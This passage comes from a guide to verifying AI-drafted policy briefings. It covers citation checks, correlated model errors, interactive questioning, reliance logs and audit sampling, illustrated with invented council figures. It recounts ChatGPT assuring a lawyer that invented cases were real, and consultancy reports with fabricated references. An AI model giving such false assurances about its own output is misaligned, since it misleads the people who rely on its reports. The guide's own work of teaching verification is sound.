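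If someone asked a chatbot how the NHS uses AI and then searched the web to confirm the answer, both answers could have come from the KPMG report. Asking the NHS avoids that problem. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but the organisations' denials don't depend on its software. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) points out that nobody has confirmed which AI system KPMG used, or how much.

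### A check for each kind of claim

The best check depends on the subtask, and each check can still miss something.

| Kind of work | Independent check | What the check can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copied figure | Find the table in the original report and read the figure, unit and year | A mistake in the report |
| Recalled fact | Open the primary source, such as the law or official notice | A later amendment |
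| Citation | Find the work, read the relevant passage and assess the study | Errors that the study doesn't reveal |
| Calculation | Recompute it from the inputs before looking at the model's result | Unsuitable inputs |
| Computer code | Run it on cases with known answers | Cases that nobody thought to test |
| Conclusion | Ask an expert who hasn't seen the answer | Mistaken beliefs common in the field |

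When tracing a figure, the analyst should read its row and column headings. The £4.2 million in the briefing might be the grant's budget rather than its spending, and the digits would match either way.

Recomputing has a similar weakness. Dividing £4.2 million by 1,400 homes gives £3,000 per home. But if 200 of those homes were funded by the previous year's spending, the right figure would be £3,500. Her spreadsheet would match the model's answer because both used the wrong number of homes. She therefore has to trace the inputs as well as repeat the calculation.

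With code, the known answers must come from somewhere other than the model that wrote it. If the model misunderstood the task, it may build the same misunderstanding into its own tests. The council's audited totals from last year would make a better test.

Like the colleague who finds the correct answers for the reliability record, an expert should get an open question, such as "What do insulation grants usually do to heating bills?" An expert who reads the briefing first may catch obvious errors but never think of evidence the briefing left out.

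A reader can use an assistant to find sources, as long as she opens them herself. The assistant's choice of pages isn't independent, so she should also run her own search for evidence against the claim.

### Whether a cited work exists, supports the claim and is sound

To check a citation, the analyst finds out whether the work exists, then whether it says what the briefing claims, then whether it is sound. Each step usually takes longer than the one before, and she can stop as soon as the citation fails.

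A lawsuit against the airline Avianca over a passenger's injured knee shows how the first two steps can fail. Steven Schwartz, one of the passenger's lawyers, used ChatGPT to research a court filing. The airline's lawyers couldn't find most of the cases he cited, and said the few they did find didn't support his points. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (Castel, 2023), the judge imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, the colleague who signed the filing and their firm.

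Castel recounts that the colleague, Peter LoDuca, had reviewed the filing for style but read none of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years, so the filing went through two lawyers without an independent check.

To test whether a work exists, the analyst should confirm that its title, authors, year and identifier all belong to the same publication. One of the invented decisions, "Varghese", was cited with a real docket number and a real volume of case reports, but these belonged to other cases, so someone who checked only that the docket number existed would have accepted the decision as real.

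Next, she opens the work and looks for the finding. For Harlow and Pike, she needs to know whether bills fell by a fifth over a whole year, in which homes, and compared with what. "Varghese" also cited real decisions that didn't support its points. One of them, *In re Rimstat*, concerned penalties for lawyers' misconduct and didn't discuss the bankruptcy rule at issue.

Finally, she assesses the study. If Harlow and Pike compared bills before and after insulation but had no comparison group, a mild winter could explain the fall in bills. She should also check whether the study has been retracted or contradicted by a later one. The briefing may have cited a study with these problems accurately, but the study's conclusion would still need better support.

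The 72% reliability rate for citations covers only the first two steps, checking that the cited work exists and that it supports the claim. In an invented breakdown, 90% of citations exist and 80% of those support the claim, which gives 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%. Confirming that a work exists would then raise the chance that the citation is right from 72% to only 80%. If 90% of accurately cited studies were also sound, about 65% of the original citations would pass all three steps.

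The Associated Press reported that the consultancy Deloitte Australia agreed in October 2025 to repay part of its fee for a government report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher who knew the field had noticed the errors.

### Why most flags from a citation checker can be wrong

Software can do the first step, and some academic conferences now use it to screen submitted papers. Suppose a checker detects 90% of false citations and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. Out of 1,000 citations, of which 20 are false, it flags 18 false ones and 98 real ones. The share of flags that are right is:

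18 ÷ (18 + 98) ≈ 16%

The checker reduces the number of citations a person has to look up from 1,000 to 116, and only two of the 884 it didn't flag are false. But if the person treated every flag as proof that a citation was false, they would be wrong five times out of six.

More of the same checker's flags would be right on the briefing, because more of the citations are false. If 10% don't exist, half of its flags are right. A citation that passes is then almost 99% likely to exist, but only about 79% likely to be right, since the checker doesn't test what the study found.

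*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested such checkers on 2,526 reference records with 14 types of error. These ranged from crude errors, such as a publication date in the future, to subtle ones, such as a real title with one or two words changed. The last column of the table applies each tool's measured rates to a collection in which 2% of citations are false.

| Tool | False citations caught | Real citations wrongly flagged | Flags that would be right |
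|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the record's digital identifier | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags are right most often, but it misses more than half of the false citations. An office that wants to catch nearly all of them would do better with one of the Claude models, though it would get more false alarms. These rates may change. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of real citations in May 2026 and 15% in September, although the model name and the test were the same.

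Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases helped it catch more false citations but slightly increased its false alarms. The same access more than tripled Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarms. The models tended to flag a work as soon as one database had no record of it, although each database is incomplete. The analyst should therefore search more than one database before deciding that a study doesn't exist. Recent work needs particular care, since GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of the real papers from 2024 and 2025.

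The best results came from running a conventional program first and passing only the uncertain records to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this method caught 99% of false citations and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones. If 2% of citations were false, about 35% of its flags would be correct. The researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark's error types, and they treat this result as an upper bound. Most of the false citations were artificial, and most of the real ones came from computer science.

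The ranking also depends on what counts as a false citation. A citation that gives the wrong conference for a real paper is a nuisance, but it isn't an invention. Accounts of the KPMG report differ on which kind of error it contains. GPTZero found that 40 of the report's 45 citation titles were fake, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, while the AI Incident Database describes citations with flawed details. A reader who needs to know whether any evidence exists would treat a fake title very differently from a flawed detail.

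### What agreement from a second model adds

Looking up a citation takes minutes, and asking another model takes seconds. Suppose both models are right about citations 72% of the time, and they give the same answer about what Harlow and Pike found. Either both are right or both have made the same mistake, so:

P(right, given agreement) = P(both right) ÷ [P(both right) + P(same wrong answer)]

If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.72 × 0.72, or 0.518, and both are wrong with probability 0.28 × 0.28, or 0.078. If two wrong answers match 10% of the time, the models give the same wrong answer with probability 0.0078. The chance that an agreed answer is right is then:

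0.5184 ÷ (0.5184 + 0.0078) ≈ 98.5%

Now suppose that the second model is wrong in 70% of the cases where the first is wrong. Both are then wrong with probability 0.28 × 0.70, or 0.196. The second model is wrong 28% of the time overall, so it is wrong alone with probability 0.084, which leaves 0.72 − 0.084, or 0.636, for both being right. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, they share a wrong answer with probability 0.118:

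0.636 ÷ (0.636 + 0.118) ≈ 84%

Agreement still raises the chance that an answer is correct, from 72% to about 84%. But about 16% of agreed answers are wrong, roughly ten times as many as there would be if the errors were independent.

The result depends on how often the models are wrong together and on how often they then give the same wrong answer.

| Chance that an agreed answer is right | Wrong answers match 10% of the time | 60% of the time | Always |
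|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 98.5% | 92% | 87% |
| Second model wrong in 70% of the cases where the first is | 97% | 84% | 76% |

Corroboration is weakened mainly when models give the same wrong answer. Models that are often wrong on the same questions still provide good corroboration if their wrong answers differ, because the disagreement exposes the error. The last column applies to yes-or-no questions, which have only one possible wrong answer, so two wrong models always agree. The analyst should therefore ask the second model "What did Harlow and Pike find?" and not "Did Harlow and Pike find a fall of a fifth?"

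### How often models make the same mistakes

The 60% comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. For 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. If the correlated example used 42% instead of 60%, agreement would raise the chance of being right to 89%.

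Using a model from another company helped only a little. On the four-option questions, two models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered much more. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 13 points more often.

Some of this may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and the study will count their agreement as a shared mistake. That would affect accurate models most. But it's unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since nearly every pair of models matched more often than chance.

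*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in newer models. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. On questions that models missed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At that rate, an agreed answer in the correlated example would be only 79% likely to be right. However, the 87% may not be directly comparable with the 60%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, any question that only one model missed would count as 100%.

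When the models voted, the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user can't tell which one to believe. Some hard questions depended on a document that the models didn't have or a court ruling more recent than their training data, so asking more models that lacked the same information couldn't help.

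Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting doesn't help. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and the vote beat that average by nearly ten points and outperformed 11 of the 15 models. A user who didn't know which model was best would have gained from voting. But if the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been correct about 98% of the time.

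Averaging numerical estimates has the same limit. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen models each answered 529 questions many times. Combining 30 answers from one model reduced the typical error by only 1.7% compared with a single answer. Independent answers with no tendency to err in one direction would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

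The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent answers, using the same correction that reduced the analyst's 50 clustered checks to about 28. Errors in one model's answers had a correlation of 0.906 across questions, so 30 answers were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Errors in answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

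Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each one. But none of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. These were fairly small, publicly downloadable models run without extended reasoning, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest systems.

In the same study, copies of a model also saw one another's answers and revised their own. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the error the copies shared barely changed. Agreement reached after discussion is therefore poor evidence that an answer is correct. The analyst should collect each model's answer before showing it any others.

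### When a second model still helps

A second model is more useful for finding doubtful claims than for confirming good ones. In the correlated example, the two models disagree about 25% of the time. When they disagree, the first model is right only 34% of the time. The analyst would expect about two disagreements among the briefing's eight citations. Those two would contain about 1.3 of the 2.2 expected errors, compared with 0.6 in two citations picked at random. She would still expect 0.9 errors among the six citations on which the models agreed.

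She can also choose a second model that makes different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify such pairs. They compressed 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts. If a program can compress two models' answers much better together than separately, the answers share patterns of wording. The researchers then compared this similarity with the models' shared mistakes on ten other tests.

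Pairs of models with less similar writing shared fewer mistakes, after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was weak (rank correlation −0.22). On a scale where zero is the amount expected by chance, shared mistakes fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. Differences in meaning alone were barely related to shared mistakes. Two models that word their answers to open questions differently, or even give different answers, may therefore still share mistakes on factual ones.

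Giving the second model different information may help more than switching to a different model. If the analyst gives it the full text of Harlow and Pike and asks for the passage on heating bills, the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. It may still misread the text, but she can check the passage herself in a minute.

The most direct way for her to measure how often the two models are right when they agree is to put the 50 citations in her reliability record to the second model. Suppose it agrees with the first on 38, of which 32 are correct. The estimated chance that an agreed citation is correct is then 84%, with a 95% interval from 70% to 93%. This estimate requires no assumption about how the two models' errors are related.

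A model shouldn't supply the correct answers for that record. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. In the correlated example, the second model would score the first at 75%, close to the true 72%. But it would mark 12% of all answers right when they were wrong, and 8% wrong when they were right.

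### Questioning the model about its own claim

According to Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT*, Schwartz tried to verify his cases by asking ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, what its source was and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and that he could find them in legal databases.

His questions had no known chance of exposing an invented case, because the model could give the same assurance whether or not the case was real. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets out when questioning can justify accepting a claim. It builds on interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a checker with limited resources questions a much more powerful system.

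The claim and the records used to check it must not change during checking. Each check that counts as evidence must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. The person checking sets an acceptance threshold in advance and rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. Clarifying questions can show where to look next, but their answers do not count as evidence.

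In the paper's main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, for example that a speaker's two sessions mustn't overlap. She then picks requirements at random and compares the model's answers with the original records. If a speaker has a session from 10:00 to 10:30 and another from 10:15 to 10:45, that check fails no matter what the model writes.

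With 20 requirements and one conflict, each random check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the conflict. Assuming she makes no mistakes, the organiser would need to see 59 random checks pass in a row to bring the chance of accepting the bad schedule below 5%. She would do better to check all 20 requirements once. Random checks are more useful when a false claim would fail a large share of them.

Freivalds' check tests the product of two large matrices, or grids of numbers, by multiplying it by a random list of zeros and ones. This takes much less work than repeating the original multiplication. Each test has at least a 50% chance of catching a wrong result, so the chance that a wrong result passes five tests is at most 1 in 32, or about 3%.

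People make mistakes while checking, so Zhang and colleagues adjust the probability that a false claim passes each check:

chance of passing ≤ 1 − c × (1 − q)

Here q is the maximum probability that a false claim would pass if the person made no mistakes, and c is the minimum probability that the person carries out the check correctly. If q is 50% and c is 95%, a false claim passes at most 52.5% of the time. Each time the claim passes a check, the person multiplies the limits for all the checks so far, and accepts the claim once the product is no higher than the chosen error rate.

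In the researchers' matrix example, a person who repeats the full multiplication could accept a wrong result up to 6.2% of the time. Five short checks that take the same total effort lower that limit to 3.3%. They also give a true claim more chances to be wrongly rejected, so the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims falls from 93.8% to 91.1%. These figures depend on how hard each task is assumed to be for a person. When the researchers assumed that the full multiplication was easier, its error rate fell to 3.4%, and the short checks lost almost all of their advantage.

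The 3.3% is the chance that a false claim is accepted, which differs from the chance that an accepted claim is false. If 28% of claims were false to begin with, at most about 1.4% of the accepted claims would be false.

The paper includes no experiment with people. In simulations, one language model questioned another about its answers to hard test questions, and the answers left unrevised were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. The mathematical guarantee holds only if someone can justify the chance of detection for each check, and a conversation between two models doesn't provide that justification.

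Schwartz made one check that could have exposed the invention. He looked up "Varghese" and couldn't find it, but supposed that the case might be unpublished or hard to get. He either cited it after that search or had already cited it and kept standing by it. One missing record doesn't always prove that a work is invented, as the citation checkers' false alarms show. But the citation placed "Varghese" in a published series of court decisions, where anyone could look for it.

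The analyst can use questions in the same way. She can ask the model for the page on which Harlow and Pike report the fall in bills, then open the study at that page. The model's answer saves her time, but the evidence comes from the study. She can't use this method on the claim that the grant is worth its cost, because Zhang and colleagues limit it to statements with a definite truth value. She can use it only on the facts and figures that support that claim.

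## Recording what was trusted and why

A reliance log is a claim-by-claim record of what someone accepted, checked or discarded, who decided, and on what grounds. Without one, a councillor reading the invented briefing can't tell which of its 40 claims the analyst compared with a source and which she took from the model, and a year later the analyst may not remember either. The log should let a later reader pick out the claims that rest on the model alone, repeat any check, and trace the consequences if the model proves unreliable at one subtask.

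### What each row holds

The analyst writes the model and version, the prompt and the files she supplied once at the top, because they are the same for the whole briefing. She adds the session date because a company can update a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Luna. She keeps the exact prompt because asking for a briefing "to support extending the grant" could have biased the answer. She also notes the edition of the annual report she used, since a later one may contain different figures.

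Every claim then gets a number and its own row. The table turns four of these invented rows on their side.

| | Claim 9 | Claim 23 | Claim 18 | Claim 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, as the model wrote it | The grant helpline took 2,300 calls | Harlow and Pike (2021) found that annual heating bills fell by a fifth | The earlier national scheme was the largest in Europe | The grant is worth its cost |
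| Subtask | Copied figure | Citation | Recalled fact | Conclusion |
| Decision | Accepted unchecked | Corrected to 12% | Discarded | Qualified: "probably worth its cost if local homes save about 12%" |
| Check used, or reason for none | None: 49 of 50 such figures were right, and no conclusion uses this one | Opened the study and read the results | None: worth less than a check would cost | Compared the wording with its four supports |
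| Source consulted | None | Harlow and Pike, page 14 | None | Claims 13, 23, 24 and 31 |
| Result | – | Bills fell 12% over the year, and by a fifth in winter only | – | Claim 23 supports a smaller saving |
| Checker and date | Analyst, 9 November | Analyst, 9 November | Analyst, 9 November | Housing officer, 10 November |
| Remaining doubt | About a 2% chance of error | The study had no comparison group | – | Nobody has measured bills in local homes |
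| Conclusions that depend on it | None | 37, 38 and 40 | None | 40 |

The analyst keeps the model's original wording in the log even after she corrects the briefing. If she replaced "a fifth" with "12%" in both places, the log would show a correct citation, and anyone who later used it to estimate the model's reliability would miss the error.

She also gives a reason for each claim she didn't check. Under the rule she used to choose her checks, the average loss from checking claim 18 would have been 5.8 minutes, including the harm from errors that the check missed. She thought the claim was worth less than that, so she cut it.

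Suppose she followed the 90-minute plan that prevents the most loss, checking 15 of the 36 rated claims and cutting claim 18. The other 20 would rest on the model alone. A reader can find them by filtering the log for accepted claims with no source. The 20 are ten copied figures, six recalled facts and four calculations, with about 1.2 expected errors in total.

Staff can use the log in a similar way to trace a fault. Suppose the office later discovers that this version of the model often rounds too early in its calculations. The office has logged 30 briefings with six calculations each, and rechecking all 180 at two minutes each would take six hours. If 60 have already passed a check, and only 25 of the other 120 support a conclusion, staff can recheck those 25 in 50 minutes. They then look up which conclusions depend on any wrong total.

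### Why "reviewed by a human" records too little

A councillor can't tell from the label "reviewed by a human" how an analyst checked a briefing. An analyst who read it for style, as the second lawyer did in the Avianca case, could truthfully use that label but would probably find none of the roughly four expected errors. An analyst who made the 15 checks would find about 2.5 of them and could use the same label.

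An organisation chart has the same weakness. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies point to a chart when someone asks who oversees their AI. It argues that better evidence includes the reviewer's name, what they have authority to decide, what should prompt them to step in, and a record of what they did when the system behaved abnormally.

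Korean lawyer 정 (2026) argues in *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다* that an empty sign-off can hurt the company that relies on it. If staff only press an approval button, they leave the appearance of a review, which makes a failure to take care easier to see. 정 says the record should show which tool and prompt produced the text, who compared it with which source, what they corrected or rejected, and who decided to use it and why. The reviewer also needs real power to reject the text.

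A short label can give readers the information they need. One example is on the web version of *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator. The page opens with a warning that an AI tool converted it from a PDF, that no human has verified the result, and that the PDF is the official version. The page gives one sentence twice in a row in slightly different words, which could be a conversion error or a mistake in the PDF.

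### Rating the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services have long had to record how far they trust their informants. The Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence devised and NATO countries still use in various forms, grades each report with a letter for the source and a number for the information. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the numbers from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 are for sources and information that cannot be judged.

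The two grades are separate because a source's reliability doesn't always match the accuracy of a particular report. A usually reliable informant who passes on a doubtful rumour might get B4, while an unreliable one whose report matches aerial photographs might get E1. With a single grade, the reader couldn't tell whether the doubt was about the informant or the report.

A language model needs a separate letter for each subtask. In the invented record, the model might get an A for copied figures and a C for citations. A new version starts at F for every subtask, which means its reliability is unknown, not that it is bad. An unchecked claim likewise gets a 6, however good the model's letter, so that nobody mistakes the model's record for a check of that claim.

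When the analyst checks a claim, she immediately updates the number that grades it. She should change the letter that grades the model only when she updates the model's reliability record, which is based on 50 checks. If she raised the claim's grade because the model seemed reliable, and then raised the model's grade because its claims had good grades, she would count the same evidence twice.

A citation adds a second source, the study itself, which needs its own grade. The log lists the weakness of Harlow and Pike's study under "remaining doubt."

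*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203, draws a similar distinction for American intelligence agencies. Part of the background was an October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring evaluations of whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly.

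ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to state, in separate sentences, how likely a judgement is and how confident they are in its basis. They must also distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, and explain what would follow if an assumption proved wrong. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires enough detail for readers to find the sources, but warns against exhaustive lists.

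ICD 203 defines "likely" as a probability of 55–80%, "very likely" as 80–95% and "almost certain" as 95–99%. On that scale, the briefing's citations are likely to be right (72%), its recalled facts are very likely to be right (86%), and its copied figures (98%) and calculations (96%) are almost certain to be right.

Medical citations, with a pooled estimate of 66%, would also count as "likely", but that estimate includes only five checks of medical citations, while the overall citation rate comes from 50 checks. The analyst should therefore apply the rule about keeping confidence separate and write the number of checks beside the percentage.

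These scales also have weaknesses. The Admiralty code sets no percentage for "usually reliable", so two people can give the same source different letters. "Confirmed by other sources" means little if those sources copied each other. A single letter for an informant who knows about ships but not politics has the same fault as an 89% average for the briefing. An office that has counted errors can avoid some of this by writing "36 of 50" instead of a letter.

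van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, raises questions about a different scale, on which reviewers grade finished intelligence reports against ICD 203. They include whether the method is reliable and valid, whether the standards are clear enough, and whether anyone should calculate an overall score. If two standards overlap, for example, one fault can cost a report marks twice. An office can test its own grades by having two people rate the same 20 rows without conferring. If they often disagree, the grades need clearer definitions or fewer levels.

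### What existing rules require

Most formal rules on AI records concern the system, and fewer require a person to record what they checked. The two duties are easy to confuse because both kinds of record are called logs.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as hiring, and some AI in regulated products, such as toys. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market, to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

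Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must also keep logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 26 doesn't generally require those people to record what they checked. Six months may be too short for decisions with long effects, although the law requires a period that suits the system's purpose. A council that deleted its logs after six months would have no logs to consult for most of a two-year extension.

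None of these duties applies yet. In 2026, the European Union moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For systems already on the market by then, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A tool that only helped draft a policy briefing probably wouldn't be high-risk, but one that decided which residents qualified for a grant might be.

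*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to decide or check. The paper proposes logging each handover of authority, point of oversight and correction, and who owned the final decision.

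These fields are useful, but the legal argument looks weak. Article 12 explicitly requires a record of the people who verified results only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. That clause would be hard to explain if ordinary event logs already had to include such people. An organisation can still have good reasons to log human checks, even if Article 12 doesn't require it.

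The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC, 2025) published its first guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. According to GRC Report's *AI in Audit Gets a Reality Check with FRC's New Guidance*, the guidance has firms keep central records of the model's architecture, data sources and training materials. In the file for each audit, the team records why it used the tool, which version it ran and how the outputs informed the audit.

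The guidance didn't change the general standard on audit documentation, ISA (UK) 230, which already requires auditors to record which items they tested, who did the work and when, and who reviewed it and to what extent. Of all these rules, that standard comes closest to requiring a reliance log.

In an example from the FRC's 2026 guidance, an auditor uses a tool to summarise a company's board minutes. The auditor must still read the minutes, and look more closely at the cited passages wherever the summary conflicts with what the auditor knows or affects the assessment of risk. The auditor then records in the audit file that the tool was used and how its output informed further work and conclusions. The example doesn't require a note of each statement the auditor corrected, so a later reader couldn't work out from the file how often the summaries were wrong.

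The same guidance assumes that firms certify a tool for a particular use, and suggests recertifying it after an update that materially changes its performance. That fits a reliability record with a separate row for each subtask and version.

Researchers who combine studies have guidance called RAISE, short for Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis. Four organisations that support this work endorsed its aims in a *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025). Under the statement, researchers are ultimately responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI. Cochrane, one of the four, says that they must also report their use of AI transparently. A paragraph in the methods section could name the tool the team used, but a reader who doubts one number in the results would still need to know whether anyone had compared that number with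 the original paper.

Some courts have asked lawyers for certificates about their use of AI. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers in his court to certify either that AI would draft no part of their filings or that a person would check any AI-drafted language against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. The federal appeals court for the region proposed a similar certificate later that year but dropped it in 2024. Starr's certificate was a promise about future filings, so it couldn't show which cases a lawyer had looked up.

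South Korea's court administration has concentrated on penalties. 정 reports that in March 2026 a task force proposed four responses to false AI-generated arguments and evidence: making parties pay costs, restricting their written statements, mentioning the conduct in the judgment, and asking the bar association to discipline the lawyer. These measures give lawyers a reason to record their checks but don't require them to.

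| Rule or guidance | About the AI system | About a person's checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 12 | Automatic record of events | Who verified the results, for remote biometric identification only |
| EU Articles 19 and 26 | Logs kept for at least six months | Competent people to oversee the system, but no general duty to log their checks |
| British audit rules and guidance | Tool's version, design and data | Items tested, who did the work and when, and how the AI's output informed the audit |
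| Evidence-synthesis statement | Transparent reporting of AI use | Researchers' responsibility for the finished review |
| Texas court order of 2023 | Nothing | A promise that a person will check |

### Costs and ways the log can fail

A full log takes time that the analyst could spend on checking. At one minute per row, 40 rows would take 40 minutes, nearly half as long as the checks. She can group the 20 unchecked claims into three lines, one for each subtask, listing the claim numbers and the reason for accepting them. This saves 17 minutes, in which she could check three more recalled facts.

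*How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, quotes a commentator who points out that the guidance refers to teams of technology specialists, which smaller firms don't have. Those firms depend heavily on outside suppliers. They can at least keep one shared page for each tool, listing the tool's version, its known faults and the supplier's answers to questions.

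People may also fill in the log later, perhaps after someone complains. By then they know which claim was wrong, and may remember having doubted it. Software can prevent some of this by recording when each row was written and saving corrections as new rows. But a timestamp on a row marked "checked" doesn't show whether anyone checked the claim.

The log can include a required field for a detail that is in the source but not in the briefing, such as the number of homes Harlow and Pike studied. This makes it harder to sign off without checking the source, but a checker could still ask a model for the number. The FRC also advises training reviewers about automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces, but training leaves no evidence that a particular check took place.

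Logs can collect private data too. If the analyst pastes a resident's complaint into the prompt, an automatic log may store the resident's name and address. She should remove such details before using the model, or refer in the log to a protected file instead of copying the text. Data-protection law overrides the six-month minimum in Article 26, so an office can't use that minimum to justify keeping personal details it would otherwise have to delete. The log also contains data about staff, who may reasonably worry that a manager will use it to count their mistakes.

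Fear of liability is probably the hardest problem. A row marked "accepted unchecked" could look like an admission of negligence if the claim turns out to be wrong, so a cautious office might prefer not to record it. 정 takes the opposite view, that a company in a dispute needs a document showing it verified the text. Both concerns are reasonable, because whether a log protects or exposes staff depends on how careful they were.

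An office can reduce the risk by deciding in advance which claims may go unchecked and writing down why. The analyst's decision on claim 9 then follows a stated policy backed by a 98% reliability rate. Managers should judge her by whether the decision was sensible when she made it. If they punish every logged error, staff will learn to log fewer errors.

### A short version for everyday use

Few answers justify a full log. 정 suggests comparing every item with its source in documents that leave the company, support decisions or affect legal rights, and checking only a sample in material for internal reference. The analyst could divide her record-keeping in the same way, with a full log for the council's briefing and a short note for most other work. A short version for the briefing might read:

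> I drafted this on 9 November with the October version of the model. I opened all eight cited studies and checked seven other claims, including the cost per home. I changed the stated fall in heating bills from a fifth to 12% and cut one background fact. I left ten copied figures, six background facts and four calculations unchecked. The recommendation depends heavily on Harlow and Pike's study, which had no comparison group.

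The note takes a couple of minutes to write and can go with the briefing as a footnote or a covering email. A reader learns from it what the analyst checked, what she changed, what she left to the model and which study to examine first. It doesn't identify the individual unchecked claims, so the analyst should save the prompt and the model's original answer with the note. Someone could then reconstruct the missing rows if the office later found a fault in the model.

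## Auditing the record by sample and after model changes

An auditor can see from the log of the invented briefing which errors the analyst found, but the analyst looked where she expected to find them. Under the 90-minute plan that catches the most errors, she checks 13 claims and finds errors in about 20% of them. The error rate is about 11% across all 36 rated claims and about 5% across the 23 she didn't check.

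If the auditor applied the 20% to the whole briefing, he would expect about seven errors, but there are about four. If he divided the errors she found by 36, he would get 7%, which is too low because it counts every unchecked claim as correct. He can't correct either figure from the checked claims alone, so he also has to sample the claims she accepted unchecked. Errors in those claims went straight to the council. And since she rarely checks copied figures, the office might never notice if the model became worse at copying them.

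### Sampling each kind of claim

Suppose the office has logged 30 briefings like the invented one. In each, the analyst checked 15 claims, cut one and accepted 20 unchecked. The auditor sorts the 1,050 claims that were not cut into four groups and checks a random sample from each, a method called stratified random sampling. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Group | Claims | Sampled | Each sampled claim stands for | Errors found | Estimated errors |
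|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied figures, unchecked | 300 | 60 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Recalled facts, unchecked | 180 | 90 | 2 | 13 | 26 |
| Calculations, unchecked | 120 | 60 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Claims the analyst checked | 450 | 90 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| All | 1,050 | 300 | – | 18 | 45 |

He weights each error by one divided by the claim's chance of selection. Each copied figure had a one in five chance, so the one error he found among them counts as five. He estimates 45 errors, or 4.3% of the claims, with a 95% interval of roughly 27 to 63.

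Without the weights he would divide 18 by 300 and get 6%. That is too high, because he sampled half of the recalled facts, where errors are common, and only a fifth of the copied figures. He sampled the recalled facts more heavily because a group with more errors needs more checks for the same precision. He included the claims that the analyst had marked as checked because she may have missed an error or ticked a row without opening the source.

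He should draw the sample after she has finished the log. If she knew in advance which claims he would look at, she could take more care over those.

### How much a clean sample shows

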